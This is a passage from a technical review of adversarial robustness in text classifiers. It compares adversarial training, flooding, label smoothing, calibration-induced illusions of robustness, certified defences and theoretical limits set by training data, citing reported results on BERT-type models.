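Adversarial training with PGD is slow because every step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. A backward pass can produce the gradient for the parameters along with the gradient for the perturbation δ, but PGD uses the parameter gradient only after the last step. FreeLB (Zhu and colleagues, 2020) instead updates the parameters with the average of their gradients from all the steps. It therefore needs no separate final pass, and the model learns from the weaker early perturbations as well as the last one. *Flooding-X* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) reports that one pass through the SST-2 training set took 260 seconds with ordinary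 fine-tuning, 1,305 with PGD and 1,041 with FreeLB. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) reports a larger saving with RoBERTa, for which PGD took 6.3 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and FreeLB took 2.6 times as long.

### Attacked sentences as training data

The older form of adversarial training for text works with real sentences. Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, write it as ordinary training on two sets:

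min_θ E_D[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)] + E_D′[ℓ(f_θ(x′), y)]

D is the original training set, and D′ contains the adversarial examples x′ that an attack found for a model trained on D, with their original labels. Adding D′ to D enlarges the training set but leaves the loss ℓ unchanged. In the notation R(f, D, D*), adding these examples therefore changes D, whereas perturbing embeddings changes f.

However, D′ depends on the model under attack. Chen and Ji repeat the attack and the retraining three to five times, since each new model has its own weaknesses. If the attack runs at every training step, the procedure becomes the adversarial loss again, with the maximum taken over sentences instead of embeddings. *Towards Adversarially Robust Text Classifiers by Learning to Reweight Clean Examples* (2022) presents a method that keeps the original training texts and learns a weight for each, using a validation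 set that includes adversarial examples. Doubling a text's weight in the loss has the same effect as including the text twice, so the method can be described as a change to either the data or the loss.

A more informative test is to compare training on sentences altered to fool the classifier with training on paraphrases made without consulting it. If the paraphrases improve robustness as much, the benefit comes from wider coverage in the data. If they improve it less, searching for the model's weaknesses contributes something.

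Altinisik and colleagues compared seven procedures on a small version of BERT. They attacked each resulting model with TextFooler and three other word-swapping attacks.

| Source of the extra training inputs | Average ASR, MR | Average ASR, IMDB | TextFooler ASR, IMDB | Training time, IMDB (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 62.0% | 63.8% | 80.6% | 79 |
| Paraphrase: language model refills hidden words | 60.3% | 61.0% | 81.3% | 113 |
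| Paraphrase: translation into another language and back | 56.5% | 41.6% | 45.9% | 211 |
| Attack: A2T, synonyms from word embeddings | 56.1% | 59.5% | 86.5% | 1,601 |
| Attack: A2T, words from a language model | 57.2% | 49.2% | 65.3% | 1,494 |
| Attack: BERT-Attack | 56.1% | 52.6% | 72.8% | 1,495 |
| Embeddings: PGD | 60.5% | 66.2% | 94.7% | 158 |
| Embeddings: PGD with a penalty for changed predictions | 61.5% | 71.4% | 91.5% | 163 |

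Altinisik and colleagues conclude that training on attacked sentences gives the best robustness. In their results, this method did best on MR, but by only 0.4 points. On IMDB, back-translation gave by far the lowest attack success rate, although it doesn't use the classifier and took about a seventh of the time. The researchers suggest that good, varied paraphrases are easier to produce from long reviews.

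Perturbing embeddings made the model less robust on IMDB on average, but PGD gave the highest accuracy on clean text for both datasets. PGD may have mainly prevented overfitting, in which a model memorises its training texts and does worse on new ones. The perturbations were also limited to a very small length, 0.003, and Altinisik and colleagues cite earlier work in which such training did better without a limit.

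Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, made a tighter comparison, because nearly all their procedures used the same list of permitted synonyms. They excluded swaps that changed a word's part of speech or made the sentence much less probable according to GPT-2, and allowed changes to at most about 10% of the words. "Offline" training attacks a finished model once and retrains it on the results, while "online" training attacks the current model at every step. They used TextFooler and their own search, BFF, which can return to an earlier partial rewrite when a later one is unsuccessful. The table gives accuracy under attack, counting a text as correct only if neither search finds an error with up to 2,000 queries per text. BoolQ contains yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs.

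| Training | SST-2 | IMDB | BoolQ | Training time on IMDB, relative to ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.5% | 41.2% | 50.0% | 1 |
| FreeLB | 82.1% | 62.5% | 55.8% | 1.8 |
| 12 random rewordings per text | 84.2% | 60.1% | 63.0% | 11.5 |
| TextFooler, offline | 83.5% | 49.0% | 61.5% | 56.1 |
| BFF, offline | 84.6% | 54.3% | 62.3% | 60.0 |
| TextFooler, online | 84.0% | 67.4% | 65.3% | 58.0 |
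| BFF, online | 85.3% | 78.9% | 68.7% | 270.7 |

On IMDB and BoolQ, random rewordings did better than either offline attack. They achieved 50% of the gain from online BFF on IMDB, 70% on BoolQ and 77% on SST-2. Extra data generated without using the model could therefore provide at least half the benefit of the best adversarial training. The rest required searching for attacks against the model as it changed during training. This split probably overstates the benefit of random rewording, because the rewordings came from the same synonym list that the attacks used. SST-2 is also a weak test, since its sentences had only about 28 permitted versions on average.

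Online BFF also improved robustness against a search method that was not used in training. Under attack by a genetic algorithm, accuracy on IMDB was 81.9%, compared with 54.1% after ordinary training.

FreeLB's large gain on IMDB contrasts with the harm that Altinisik and colleagues found from perturbing embeddings. The networks, training settings and attacks all differed, and Ivgi and Berant's attacks could change far fewer words. Liu and colleagues found that PGD raised BERT's accuracy against unrestricted TextFooler from 20.5% to 37.2% on AG News, but only from 24.5% to 26.3% on IMDB. Training on perturbed embeddings evidently protects against real word swaps in some settings and hardly at all in others.

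### Flooding and label smoothing

Two cheaper methods change the loss without using any adversarial examples. Ishida and colleagues introduced flooding in 2020 to prevent overfitting. It replaces the loss ℓ of each batch of training texts with

|ℓ − b| + b

where b is a chosen "flood level". With b = 0.10, a batch with a loss of 0.30 keeps that loss, because |0.30 − 0.10| + 0.10 = 0.30. A batch with a loss of 0.04 gets |0.04 − 0.10| + 0.10 = 0.16. Below the flood level, a lower ℓ means a higher flooded loss, so the next update pushes ℓ back up towards 0.10.

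Liu and colleagues explain why this might help against attacks. Once the loss hovers around b, an update that lowers it often precedes one that raises it, and the two nearly cancel. What remains is approximately

θ_{n+1} ≈ θ_{n−1} − (η²/2) ∇_θ ‖g(θ_{n−1})‖²

where g is now the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The parameters drift towards a region where this gradient is small, so the loss there is flat. But this flatness concerns changes to the parameters, while an attacker changes the input. Liu and colleagues partly fill the gap by adding random noise to the input embeddings, which raised the loss of the flooded model less than that of the others they tested. Random noise is still a much weaker test than a search for the worst change.

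The result of flooding depends heavily on b, the level around which it holds the training loss. Flooding-X sets b by checking whether an update that helps one batch also helps the others. When updates begin to conflict, the model is starting to overfit, and the training loss at that point becomes b.

Fine-tuning with flooding reportedly made BERT much more robust to TextFooler. Accuracy under attack rose from 10.8% to 34.9% on SST-2, from 24.5% to 40.5% on IMDB and from 20.5% to 42.4% on AG News. On SST-2, flooding took only about 5% longer than ordinary fine-tuning.

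Wang and Lin did not reproduce gains of this size. In their tests on SST-2, Flooding-X raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 6.6% to 11.6%, but lowered RoBERTa's from 7.8% to 5.4% and DeBERTa's from 8.6% to 7.4%. Across three models and four datasets, it improved accuracy under attack in 7 of 12 cases. Training length may explain part of the discrepancy, because flooding has no effect until the loss falls below b. Liu and colleagues trained for ten passes through the data, while Wang and Lin trained for four.

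Label smoothing changes the target that the model learns to match. Ordinary training sets the target y to 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. With C labels and a smoothing coefficient α, the new target for each label is

y(1 − α) + α/C

For the four topics of AG News and α = 0.2, the target is 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.85 for the correct label and 0.05 for each of the others. A model that matches these targets exactly has a loss of 0.59. If it becomes more confident and assigns 0.997 to the correct label and 0.001 to each of the others, its loss rises to 1.04. With ordinary targets, the same change would lower the loss from 0.16 to 0.003.

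*In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* (2022) reports that label smoothing improves robustness to word-level attacks across several tasks and models, including on texts from outside the training domain. It leaves the theoretical explanation open. In Wang and Lin's tests, standard label smoothing raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack in all 12 cases, though often only slightly. On SST-2, BERT's accuracy rose from 6.6% to 12.3% and DeBERTa's from 8.6% to 22.2%. On MRPC, a paraphrase recognition task, BERT's rose only from 2.3% to 6.3%. These experiments applied flooding and smoothing to every training text, but researchers have also tried both on selected texts.

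### When confidence misleads the attack

Most attacks, including TextFooler, use the model's confidence scores to choose how to change the input. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) argues that some training procedures make these scores useless to the attacker without making the model more robust.

Their argument concerns calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Of the predictions that a well-calibrated model makes with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. A classifier first computes an unscaled score l_c for each label c, known as a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a number T beforehand:

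P(c | x; T) = exp(l_c/T) / Σ_i exp(l_i/T)

T is normally 1. Lowering it makes the model more confident and raising it makes the model less confident. Neither changes the ranking of the labels, so the predictions stay the same.

Suppose a text with two possible labels has logits of 4 and 0, and deleting a certain word reduces the 4 to 2. At temperature T = 1, confidence falls from 0.982 to 0.881, and the attacker learns that the word matters. At T = 0.1, it falls from 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ to 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹, and both numbers round to exactly 1 in single precision. At T = 100, it falls from 0.510 to 0.505, which is also a weak signal. The same word swaps would flip the label at all three temperatures, but the attack has trouble finding them at T = 0.1 and T = 100.

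Raina and colleagues found that lowering the temperature of an ordinary DeBERTa model raised its accuracy on the MR film reviews under the TextFooler attack from 17.8% to 54.4%. None of this gain was real robustness, because the change left the model's prediction for every possible text the same.

Training can produce the same effect by accident. Danskin Descent Direction (DDi), an adversarial training method from image recognition, produced a model whose confidence on clean text averaged 99.97%. Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to gradient normalisation, a step that rescales the gradients. They added this step to ordinary training, to PGD and to ASCC, a method that perturbs a word's embedding only within the region spanned by its synonyms. In all three cases, the resulting models were extremely confident and seemed much more robust.

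To correct for this, an evaluator chooses the T that best fits the model's probabilities to a labelled validation set, attacks the rescaled model, and tests the resulting texts on the original model. The table gives accuracy under attack on MR before and after this correction.

| Training | TextFooler, before | TextFooler, after | DeepWordBug, before | DeepWordBug, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, temperature lowered afterwards | 54.4% | 17.8% | 65.6% | 21.6% |
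| Ordinary, with gradient normalisation | 47.2% | 18.8% | 59.1% | 21.1% |
| DDi | 56.5% | 18.4% | 66.7% | 22.9% |
| PGD, with gradient normalisation | 58.0% | 17.7% | 67.0% | 25.7% |
| ASCC, with gradient normalisation | 54.3% | 15.1% | 67.4% | 26.8% |

The ordinary model, without rescaling, scored 17.8% against TextFooler and 20.1% against DeepWordBug. After the correction, the gains against TextFooler almost disappeared, while PGD and ASCC kept gains of about 6 and 7 points against DeepWordBug. FreeLB, also corrected, scored 19.5% against TextFooler and 24.5% against DeepWordBug. Adding DeepWordBug's adversarial examples to the training set raised these scores to 22.4% and 37.4%, so the largest real gain was against the attack that had supplied the training texts.

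Making the ordinary model underconfident with a very high temperature created a smaller illusion of robustness, raising its accuracy to 21.0% under TextFooler and 32.2% under DeepWordBug. Fitting the temperature to the validation set did not remove this illusion, but searching directly for the temperature at which the attack worked best lowered accuracy to 17.8% and 22.0%.

The correction requires the logits, and an attacker who sees only rounded probabilities may be unable to recover them. Such an attacker could instead reuse texts that fooled an ordinary model. Raina and colleagues found that these texts lowered the DDi model's accuracy, but not as low as the ordinary model's. Extreme confidence may therefore hinder some real attackers, but it does not reduce the number of adversarial examples.

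Raina and colleagues did not test flooding or label smoothing, and Liu and colleagues describe no calibration check for Flooding-X. These methods may create a smaller illusion of robustness, because both discourage the extreme overconfidence behind the largest false gains. With two labels and α = 0.2, for example, label smoothing trains the model toward a confidence of 90%, which is far from either extreme. This conjecture still needs to be tested by repeating the attacks with rescaled logits.

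A high temperature during training seems to give a real improvement in robustness. Raina and colleagues divided the logits by 200 during training, so the model had to push them much further apart to reach a low loss. With gradient normalisation and after the correction, this raised accuracy from 18.8% to 26.8% under TextFooler and from 21.1% to 35.2% under DeepWordBug, while accuracy on clean text fell by 1 point. They suggest that larger gaps between logits make a label harder to flip. This cannot be the whole explanation, since multiplying every logit by the same factor also multiplies the effect of each swap. They leave a rigorous account to future work.

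Wang and Lin's benchmark includes this method with a training temperature of 10. For DeBERTa on MR, they report that accuracy under TextFooler rose from 9.9% to 47.8%, a gain of about 38 points. Raina and colleagues measured a gain of 8 points after correction on the same dataset with the same type of model. A model trained at a temperature of 10 and used at 1 will tend to be extremely confident. Wang and Lin cite the warning about illusory robustness, but they describe running the attacks with default settings and don't mention rescaling, so much of the reported gain may be illusory.

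Both studies tested BERT-type encoders with at most 567 million parameters. Wang and Lin left out Llama 3 and Phi-3 because they were less accurate on the clean versions of the tasks. The size of the illusion in large generative models is therefore still unknown.

### Guarantees for a stated set of swaps

Accuracy under attack is an upper limit on robustness, because a better search may find errors that the first one missed. Certified training replaces the search with a proof. In 2019, Jia et al. and Huang et al. each applied interval bound propagation to word substitutions. The method starts from a fixed list of permitted synonyms for each word and calculates the smallest and largest value each embedding coordinate can take. It then passes these intervals through the network, layer by layer. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest possible score,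 no combination of permitted swaps can change the prediction.

Suppose a word and its only synonym have embeddings (0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.3). The first coordinate, a, lies between 0.2 and 0.5, and the second, b, between 0.1 and 0.3. If the correct label's lead over its rival is 2a − b, the lowest possible lead is 2 × 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.1. This is positive, so the prediction is certified. Certified training minimises the loss at such worst-case bounds, which pushes the lowest lead up.

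The intervals also include combinations of values that no word has, such as a = 0.2 with b = 0.3, so the interval for the lead runs from 0.1 to 0.9 even though the actual leads are 0.3 and 0.7. If every lead were 0.2 lower, both words would still get the correct label, but the lower bound would be −0.1 and the proof would fail. The bounds get looser with every layer. Ivgi and Berant note that in transformers they become too loose to be practical, and Altinisik and colleagues add that the method requires changes to the network's structure, which makes it hard to use with a pre-trained model.

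Randomised smoothing avoids both problems by treating the network as a black box. SAFER, which Ye and colleagues introduced in 2020, makes many copies of a text with random synonym swaps and averages the model's predictions for them. Two texts that differ by a few permitted swaps share many of their possible random copies, which limits how far their averages can differ. If the winning label leads by more than this limit, SAFER certifies the prediction. The method needs many runs of the model for each text and, according to Chen and Ji, lowers accuracy on clean text. Altinisik and colleagues cite earlier findings that smoothing, though a strong defence, tends to do worse against actual attacks than adversarial training on embeddings.

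Neither kind of proof relies on an attack's search, so miscalibration cannot inflate the result. However, the guarantee covers only the listed swaps, not typos, paraphrases or synonyms missing from the list, and a listed swap may change the correct label. Ivgi and Berant found that TextFooler's rules allowed "compelling" to become "unconvincing" in a film review. A model certified against that swap must give both versions the same label, so it will misclassify one of them.

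## Theoretical arguments that the data limits robustness

Even with the best training procedures, models were less accurate under attack than on clean text. The training data may limit what any procedure can achieve, and theorists have given three main reasons to think so: robust accuracy may require more examples than ordinary accuracy, models may fit a dataset better by relying on fragile patterns, and for some data distributions no robust classifier may exist.

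Most of the supporting evidence comes from images. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviews 77 papers on how data affects adversarial robustness, selected from more than 4,359 potentially relevant papers in leading machine learning, computer vision, computational linguistics and security venues. Most of the 77 discuss data in general terms but run their experiments only on image datasets, and most derive their theory from simple synthetic distributions. Xiong and colleagues warn that the findings may not generalise to other domains. An attacker can change every pixel of an image by a tiny amount, but the smallest change to a text replaces a whole character, so each argument needs to be checked separately for language models.

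### Robust accuracy may need more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study a task with two classes. Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input x is a list of d numbers:

x = yθ + σz

The positive class is centred on θ and the negative class on −θ. The vector θ has length √d, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. The vector z is Gaussian noise, independent across coordinates, and σ sets its strength.

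A single labelled example can be enough for ordinary accuracy. Multiplying x by its label gives a noisy copy of θ, called w. The classifier labels each new input by the sign of its dot product with w. If σ is at most a certain constant times d^(1/4), then with high probability this classifier has an error rate of at most 1%, because the signal adds up across the coordinates while the noise largely cancels out.

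An attacker who can shift each coordinate by up to ε can choose the directions so that every shift lowers the correct label's score. The total drop is ε times the sum of the absolute values of w's entries. Noise in w makes this sum larger. Averaging more training examples reduces the noise, and therefore how far the attacker can lower the score.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that, with σ near the top of this range, the number of examples n needed for robust accuracy satisfies

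c₁ε²√d / log d ≤ n ≤ c₂ε²√d

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. The upper bound holds for ε up to 1/4. The lower bound applies to every learning algorithm, however much computing power it has. With fewer examples, the expected error under attack is close to 50%, no better than always predicting the same label.

For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.25, one of their formulas guarantees that 64ε²√d = 400 examples are enough when σ is at most 0.31, but their more exact bound shows that one example is enough at this low noise level.

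The gap appears when there is more noise. For illustration, suppose σ = 5 and every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1. With one training example, the correct label's score averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so fewer than 1 in 10,000 new inputs get the wrong label. The absolute values of w's entries add up to about 40,700. Shifting every input coordinate by 0.25 can therefore lower the score by about 10,200, which makes the classifier get about half of the inputs wrong. Averaging three training examples reduces the error under these shifts to about 0.5%.

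The gap between one example and three is small, but it grows with the dimension. With d = 100 million and σ = 50, one example still gives excellent ordinary accuracy, but getting the error under attack below 1% takes about 120 examples.

Experiments on images show a similar pattern. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Under attack, the network classified its training images almost perfectly but only 47% of test images correctly. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of test images correctly. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 images of house numbers, accuracy without an attack stopped improving at a much smaller training set size than accuracy under attack did.

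Schmidt and colleagues also show that the gap can disappear. In their second synthetic task, every coordinate is exactly +1 or −1 and agrees with the class's pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many examples to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes any shift smaller than 1, so one example is enough. Adding a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of examples a network needed on MNIST, a set of nearly black-and-white handwritten digits, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. The need for extra data therefore depends on both the data distribution and the model.

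Text is like the second task in being discrete. A spell-checker acts like rounding when it maps many misspellings to one word. Replacing each group of synonyms with a single word would be similar, but it could remove distinctions that the label depends on. Schmidt and colleagues also point out that prior information about θ could reduce the number of examples needed. BERT's pre-training may supply such information, in which case the size of the fine-tuning set understates how much relevant data the model has seen.

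A larger fine-tuning set does not by itself make BERT robust. Yelp has about 60 times as many training texts as MR, yet Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy to 6.6% on Yelp and 11.5% on MR. This comparison does not refute the sample-size argument, because they used ordinary fine-tuning rather than adversarial training, and Yelp reviews are much longer, which gives the attack more words to swap. A fairer test would be to adversarially train one model on increasingly large subsets of the same text dataset, as Schmidt and colleagues did with images.

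### Fragile patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that classifiers are fragile because they learn patterns that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For labels of +1 and −1, a feature is ρ-useful if

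E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0

It is γ-robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst permitted perturbation δ:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, with γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose that f is always 1 or −1 and matches the label in 80% of texts. Its usefulness is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If an attacker can reverse it in an eighth of the texts where it matches, it still matches in 70%, and its robust usefulness is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the attacker can reverse it in five-eighths of them, it matches in only 30%, and its robust usefulness is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. Ordinary training rewards a model equally for using robust and non-robust features.

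To test this account, Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove the non-robust features from a training set, using an adversarially trained network. For each training image, they took another image at random and adjusted its pixels until the network's last internal layer responded to both images in the same way. They then gave the adjusted image the first image's label. New networks trained on the adjusted images in the ordinary way were accurate and fairly robust on unmodified test images. When the researchers built the images with an ordinarily trained network instead, networks trained on them were accurate but had almost no robustness.

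In the notation R(f, D, D*), this experiment changes D and keeps the training procedure ordinary. But the network used to build the robust images was adversarially trained, so the new dataset retains some of the effect of adversarial training.

A second experiment kept only the non-robust features. For each image, the researchers picked a target class, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary classifier predict that class, and changed the image's label to match. A picture of a dog might still look like a dog but have the label "cat". They trained new networks on these apparently mislabelled images and tested them on clean images with correct labels. They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet.

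| Training set | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Adversarial images, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Adversarial images, target fixed by original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When the targets are random, the perturbation may add a little robust information about the new label, and Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Goh that finds a small effect of this kind. Fixed targets avoid this problem. If every dog has the label "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will mislabel clean pictures of dogs as cats. An accuracy of 43.7% is therefore strong evidence that the perturbations contain patterns that also predict the labels of ordinary images.

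The experiment does not show that all adversarial examples have this origin. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new model cannot learn to classify clean images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular model's weights, which is a model-centric explanation.

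Researchers also dispute what non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines whether they are useful beyond the classification task they came from. If they are as useful as natural features, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are small, predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

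In text, a single predictive word can be a non-robust feature even when people can see it and understand why it is predictive. A reader can see why "contrived" suggests a negative review, but a classifier that relies on that word alone is easy to fool with a synonym.

Researchers could repeat the second experiment on text by relabeling each of TextFooler's adversarial texts with the class that the attacked model predicted, then training a new model on them. The result would be harder to interpret because some word swaps change a text's sentiment, so the new model could succeed by learning ordinary meaning.

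Data that contains non-robust features may still allow a robust solution. Ilyas and colleagues describe a synthetic dataset on which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Standard losses produce an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training produces the robust one, so the loss function determines whether the model relies on the fragile patterns in the data.

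### Adversarial examples that fool several models

If models trained on similar data learn the same non-robust features, an adversarial example made for one should often fool another. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five image architectures on the fixed-target version of the mislabelled data. The architectures that learned more from this data, as measured by accuracy on clean images, were also more vulnerable to adversarial examples made for the original network.

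For text, Jin and colleagues tested transfer in every direction among BERT and two older networks, InferSent and ESIM, which decide whether one sentence follows from another. The table compares the resulting error rates with those on the original texts.

| Dataset | Model tested | Error, original texts | Error, texts that fooled another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Convolutional network | 10.8% | 25.1% (recurrent), 15.9% (BERT) |
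| IMDB | Recurrent network | 10.2% | 15.1% (convolutional), 14.9% (BERT) |
| IMDB | BERT | 9.1% | 9.8% (convolutional), 12.1% (recurrent) |
| SNLI | InferSent | 15.7% | 50.6% (ESIM), 41.8% (BERT) |
| SNLI | ESIM | 13.5% | 37.3% (InferSent), 45.4% (BERT) |
| SNLI | BERT | 10.6% | 32.3% (InferSent), 40.7% (ESIM) |

On IMDB, the error rate rose by 5 points or less in five of the six cases. In the sixth, it rose by 14 points when the convolutional network was given texts made for the recurrent one. Those two networks start from the same pre-trained word vectors, so their shared errors may come from the vectors as well as from the film reviews. On SNLI, the error rate rose by 22 to 35 points.

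The IMDB results give little support to the idea that all models trained on one dataset share the same weaknesses. However, TextFooler stops editing a text as soon as the first model changes its answer, so the text may be altered only just enough to fool that model. A second model with similar weaknesses could still classify it correctly.

The SNLI results fit the shared-feature account better, although altered meanings probably explain part of them. In Jin and colleagues' human check, the labels of original and adversarial texts agreed in 85% of SNLI cases. Even if the correct labels had changed in the other 15%, that would not fully explain rises of 22 to 35 points.

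### When a robust classifier exists

The first two arguments assume that a robust classifier exists and explain why models fail to learn it. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) ask which data distributions allow a robust classifier to exist. They consider attackers who can move an input by up to ε, and call a classifier robust if such attacks cause errors on at most a small share r of inputs.

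They prove that a robust classifier can exist only if the data is concentrated. At least one class must have a share of 1 − r or more of its inputs inside a set S whose volume satisfies

Vol(S) ≤ C · e^(−dε)

C is the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class. If the classes are equally common, a similar condition applies to all of them.

The proof relies on the fact that, in high dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume lies close to its boundary. An input is safe only if it lies at least ε inside its class's region. If the region is a ball of radius 1 in 100 dimensions, the part at least 0.1 inside the boundary is a ball of radius 0.9, whose volume is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%, of the whole. A classifier can therefore be robust only if nearly all of the class's inputs lie in that smaller ball.

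Concentration alone does not guarantee a robust classifier, because two classes could be concentrated in the same place, so Pal and colleagues add a condition on the distance between classes. Suppose each class has a small set that contains all but a share r of its inputs, and at most a share s of its inputs lie within 2ε of another class's set. Then there is a classifier with an error of at most r + s under attack. It predicts a class everywhere within ε of that class's set, with adjustments where these zones overlap.

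This result limits the scope of earlier proofs that adversarial examples are unavoidable. Those proofs apply to data that is spread out, and their guarantees become empty if the data is concentrated enough. However, Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists, but not that practical training can find it. In their survey, Xiong and colleagues use "concentration" in almost the opposite sense, to mean how quickly errors spread when every input can move a little, so high concentration in their sense makes a dataset less robust.

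Volume is a poor guide to text, regardless of the apparent conflict between measurements on text and Pal and colleagues' theory. There are only finitely many texts up to a given length, and a finite set of points has zero volume in any embedding space. The distance between classes is more informative. For a word-swapping attack, the natural test is whether the permitted swaps can turn a positive text and a negative text into the same sentence. If they can, no classifier is robust on both. Swaps that reverse a text's sentiment, such as "compelling" to "unconvincing", can make this possible, so some of the limits on robustness come from the attack's rules rather than the dataset.

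Robustness can also change when the meaning of the data stays the same. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding and colleagues (2019) transformed MNIST and CIFAR-10 in ways that preserve what the images show, and found that the robustness of adversarially trained models varied across the resulting datasets. They conclude that results on a single dataset may not reliably show how good a robust training method is. A comparable experiment on text might convert all training and test text to lower case, then repeat the training and the attack.

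### Model size and smooth fitting

*Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) discusses Schmidt and colleagues' result together with bounds on model size, and concludes that robust training needs both a lot of data and many parameters.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove such a bound. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest possible ratio between a change in a model's output and the change in its input. If the two labels are −1 and +1, a model with L = 10 could change its output from 1 to 0 when the input moves by 0.1. With L = 1, the same move changes the output by at most 0.1. For n training examples of dimension d and a model with p parameters, the bound is roughly

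L ≥ √(nd/p)

This leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. With n = 10,000 and d = 1,000, nd is 10^7. A model with 10^5 parameters must then have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 10, while for a model with 10^7 parameters the minimum is about 1. The larger model can therefore be about ten times smoother on the same data.

The theorem has four conditions:

- The model's output must depend smoothly on its parameters, and the parameters must not be extremely large.
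- The inputs must come from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, or from a mixture of such distributions. Isoperimetry means that the output of any smooth function stays close to its average for nearly all inputs, and increasingly so in higher dimensions.
- The labels must contain some noise that the inputs cannot explain.
- The model must fit the training data so closely that its average squared error is below the level of that noise.

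The proof starts with one fixed function and n random labels. Isoperimetry makes it hard for a smooth function to equal −1 on a substantial share of inputs and +1 on another, so its chance of fitting all the labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). Among N such functions, the chance that at least one fits is at most N times as large. A model with p parameters behaves roughly like a collection of e^p functions. A good fit is therefore very unlikely unless p is at least about nd/L², and rearranging this gives the bound.

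The bound is close to the best possible for standard distributions, such as points spread evenly over a sphere. A model with n(d + 1) parameters can store all n d-dimensional training examples and their labels, place a smooth bump around each example, and fit all the labels with a small Lipschitz constant. A smooth fit to the data therefore exists, but a small model cannot represent it.

The lower limit on the Lipschitz constant is much weaker without isoperimetry. For that case, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) gives a limit of order √(n/p), which does not depend on the dimension. In the example with 10^5 parameters, the limit falls from 10 to about 0.3 and no longer rules out a smooth model. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains that when the dimension is high and a smooth function's Lipschitz constant is moderate, isoperimetry gives a tighter limit than a general-purpose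 bound on how well the function can match random labels.

Bubeck and Sellke compared their bound with published experiments on MNIST. They adjusted the bound because images have fewer effective dimensions than pixels, and the result suggests that a robust model needs 10^6 to 10^7 parameters. In the experiments, accuracy under attack jumped at about 2 × 10^5 parameters and continued to improve up to about 3 × 10^6. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative. The theorem concerns training error and the Lipschitz constant, whereas the experiments measured accuracy on attacked test images.

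Stopping training before the model fits the noise can also avoid the bound. Flooding similarly prevents a very close fit, but its benefits for BERT varied widely between studies, so avoiding such a fit does not reliably make a model robust.

The bound for BERT depends heavily on how the dimension of the texts is estimated. BERT has 110 million parameters and represents each token by 768 numbers. If every number counts as a dimension, a 20-word MR review has about 15,000 dimensions, and the lower limit on L for the full training set is about 1.1. For Yelp, which has many more texts and longer ones, the limit is about 24. If the texts effectively vary in only 100 dimensions, the limits fall to about 0.1 and 0.7, and BERT has enough parameters for a smooth fit on either dataset. TextFooler's attacks on BERT succeed on both datasets, so under the low estimate a lack of parameters cannot explain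 BERT's vulnerability. Under the high estimate it could be part of the explanation on Yelp, but only if text embeddings satisfy isoperimetry, which neither Bubeck and Sellke's theorem nor their comparison with image data establishes.

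## Predicting robustness from properties of the whole training set

If the training data limits robustness, measurements of that data should help predict how robust a classifier will be. Dang and colleagues tested this on text classifiers. They summarised each fine-tuning set in 13 numbers and trained a simple statistical model to predict the attack success rate (ASR) from those numbers. The model can estimate the ASR for a new dataset before anyone fine-tunes or attacks a classifier.

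### A dataset made of datasets

The study treats a whole fine-tuning set as one example. Its 13 features are the input, and the ASR of a classifier fine-tuned on it is the value to predict. To get enough examples, Dang and colleagues drew 500 small training sets from nine public corpora:

- AG News, with its four topics
- DBpedia, with encyclopedia entries in 14 categories
- Yahoo Answers, with questions in ten topics
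- Amazon reviews and Yelp reviews, each in a "Polarity" version with two labels and a "Full" version with five
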